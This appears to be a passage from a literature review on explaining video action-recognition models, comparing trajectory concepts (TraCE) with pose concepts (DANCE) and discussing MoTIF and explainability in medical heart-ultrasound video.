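TraCE uses trajectories instead of joints. It follows points through a short clip, usually of 16 frames, using optical flow, and groups similar paths into concepts. A path can belong to a person, a ball or a pushed cup. On clips with annotated boxes, 63.5% of the support for TraCE's top concepts fell on the object the person was handling, compared with 7.6% for DANCE. On a set of Something-Something V2 actions with opposite directions, TraCE was 84.9% accurate, compared with 81.7% for DANCE and 86.6% for an ordinary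 classifier.

In the user study, 50 people rated how well each concept matched the clips that activated it most strongly. As a control, the researchers sometimes replaced the concept with a random one of the same type.

| Type of concept | Rating of the real concept | Rating of a random concept |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories (TraCE) | 4.22 | 2.67 |
| Poses (DANCE) | 2.52 | 2.55 |
| Phrases from GPT-5.4 | 2.27 | 1.86 |

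The drop from 4.22 to 2.67 in the control shows that viewers were responding to the match between concept and clip, not just rating moving pictures generously. DANCE's score did not drop. *TraCE* suggests that many of the clips showed simple movements, for which different pose sequences look alike. This could explain why the scores are equal but not why they are low, since similar-looking poses that fitted the clips should all have scored well. A likelier reason for the low scores is that some of the clips show objects and hands rather than whole bodies.

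The fall from 4.3 to 2.5 shows how much ratings depend on the choice of clips. Each study used material that suited its own new method, and that method averaged more than 4. In at least 93% of responses, viewers preferred TraCE's explanations to DANCE's. But the two methods train different classifiers, so viewers were comparing explanations of different models. Their preference therefore cannot show which explanation described its own model better.

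*TraCE* acknowledges that interpretability alone does not establish faithfulness, and adds a test that needs no viewers. On clips with a labelled direction, removing the concepts that pointed in the true direction of movement lowered accuracy from 81.1% to 56.9%. When the same number of other concepts were removed at random, accuracy was 82.1%. This is strong evidence that the new classifier uses the directions its concepts represent, but it does not show that an ordinary classifier on the same network would use them.

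With trajectories, the method is still limited to a fixed list of concepts. The groups come from the training videos, so the method has to describe an unusual movement with the nearest concepts available.

A single list of concepts for the whole clip can also obscure when each one mattered. MoTIF, the method in *Concepts in Motion* (2025), therefore scores concepts separately in successive stretches of a video. On UCF101, the top four concepts in a stretch had an average overlap of 0.92 with the top four for the whole video, so a single list would lose little. The overlap was only 0.67 on Breakfast, where people prepare food in several stages.

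### Medical video

*Explainability of deep learning models in medical video analysis*, a 2023 survey by Kolarik and colleagues, draws on 87 publications. These include general work on explanation and work on medical images, so only some of them provided evidence on medical video.

The survey's main criticism of explanation techniques for video is that they treat space and time together and do not distinguish the role of movement in a decision. This was too sweeping as a statement about all video research, because Hiley and colleagues had tried to separate the two by 2019. The criticism was still important for medicine, because a doctor who receives an estimate of ejection fraction needs to know whether the model responded to the heart's contraction or to the look of the tissue.

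The survey also found that researchers had not sufficiently evaluated the quality of explanations. They disagreed on what a good explanation requires, listing fidelity, stability, ease of understanding and many other properties, and had no agreed set of tests. The survey warned that doctors already have too many patients and too much data, so a badly presented explanation creates extra work.

Later work on heart ultrasound has supplied some of the missing measurements. Noh and Chan's consistency scores compare maps with one another and with the outline of the ventricle. In the study by Reynaud and colleagues, three clinicians judged whether generated videos looked real. A doctor would also need to know whether an explanation improves a diagnosis, which neither result shows.

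Cardiologists' ratings of explanations could be especially misleading for heart scans. The ventricle is the obvious place to look, so a map that always highlights it will seem reasonable even when the model's estimate is badly wrong. To test whether explanations help, researchers could ask one group of cardiologists to estimate ejection fraction with the model's answer alone, a second with the answer and its explanation, and a third with the answer and an explanation from another patient's scan. The test should include many scans on which the model errs. If the third group did as well as the second, any benefit would not have come from what the explanations showed about the scan.
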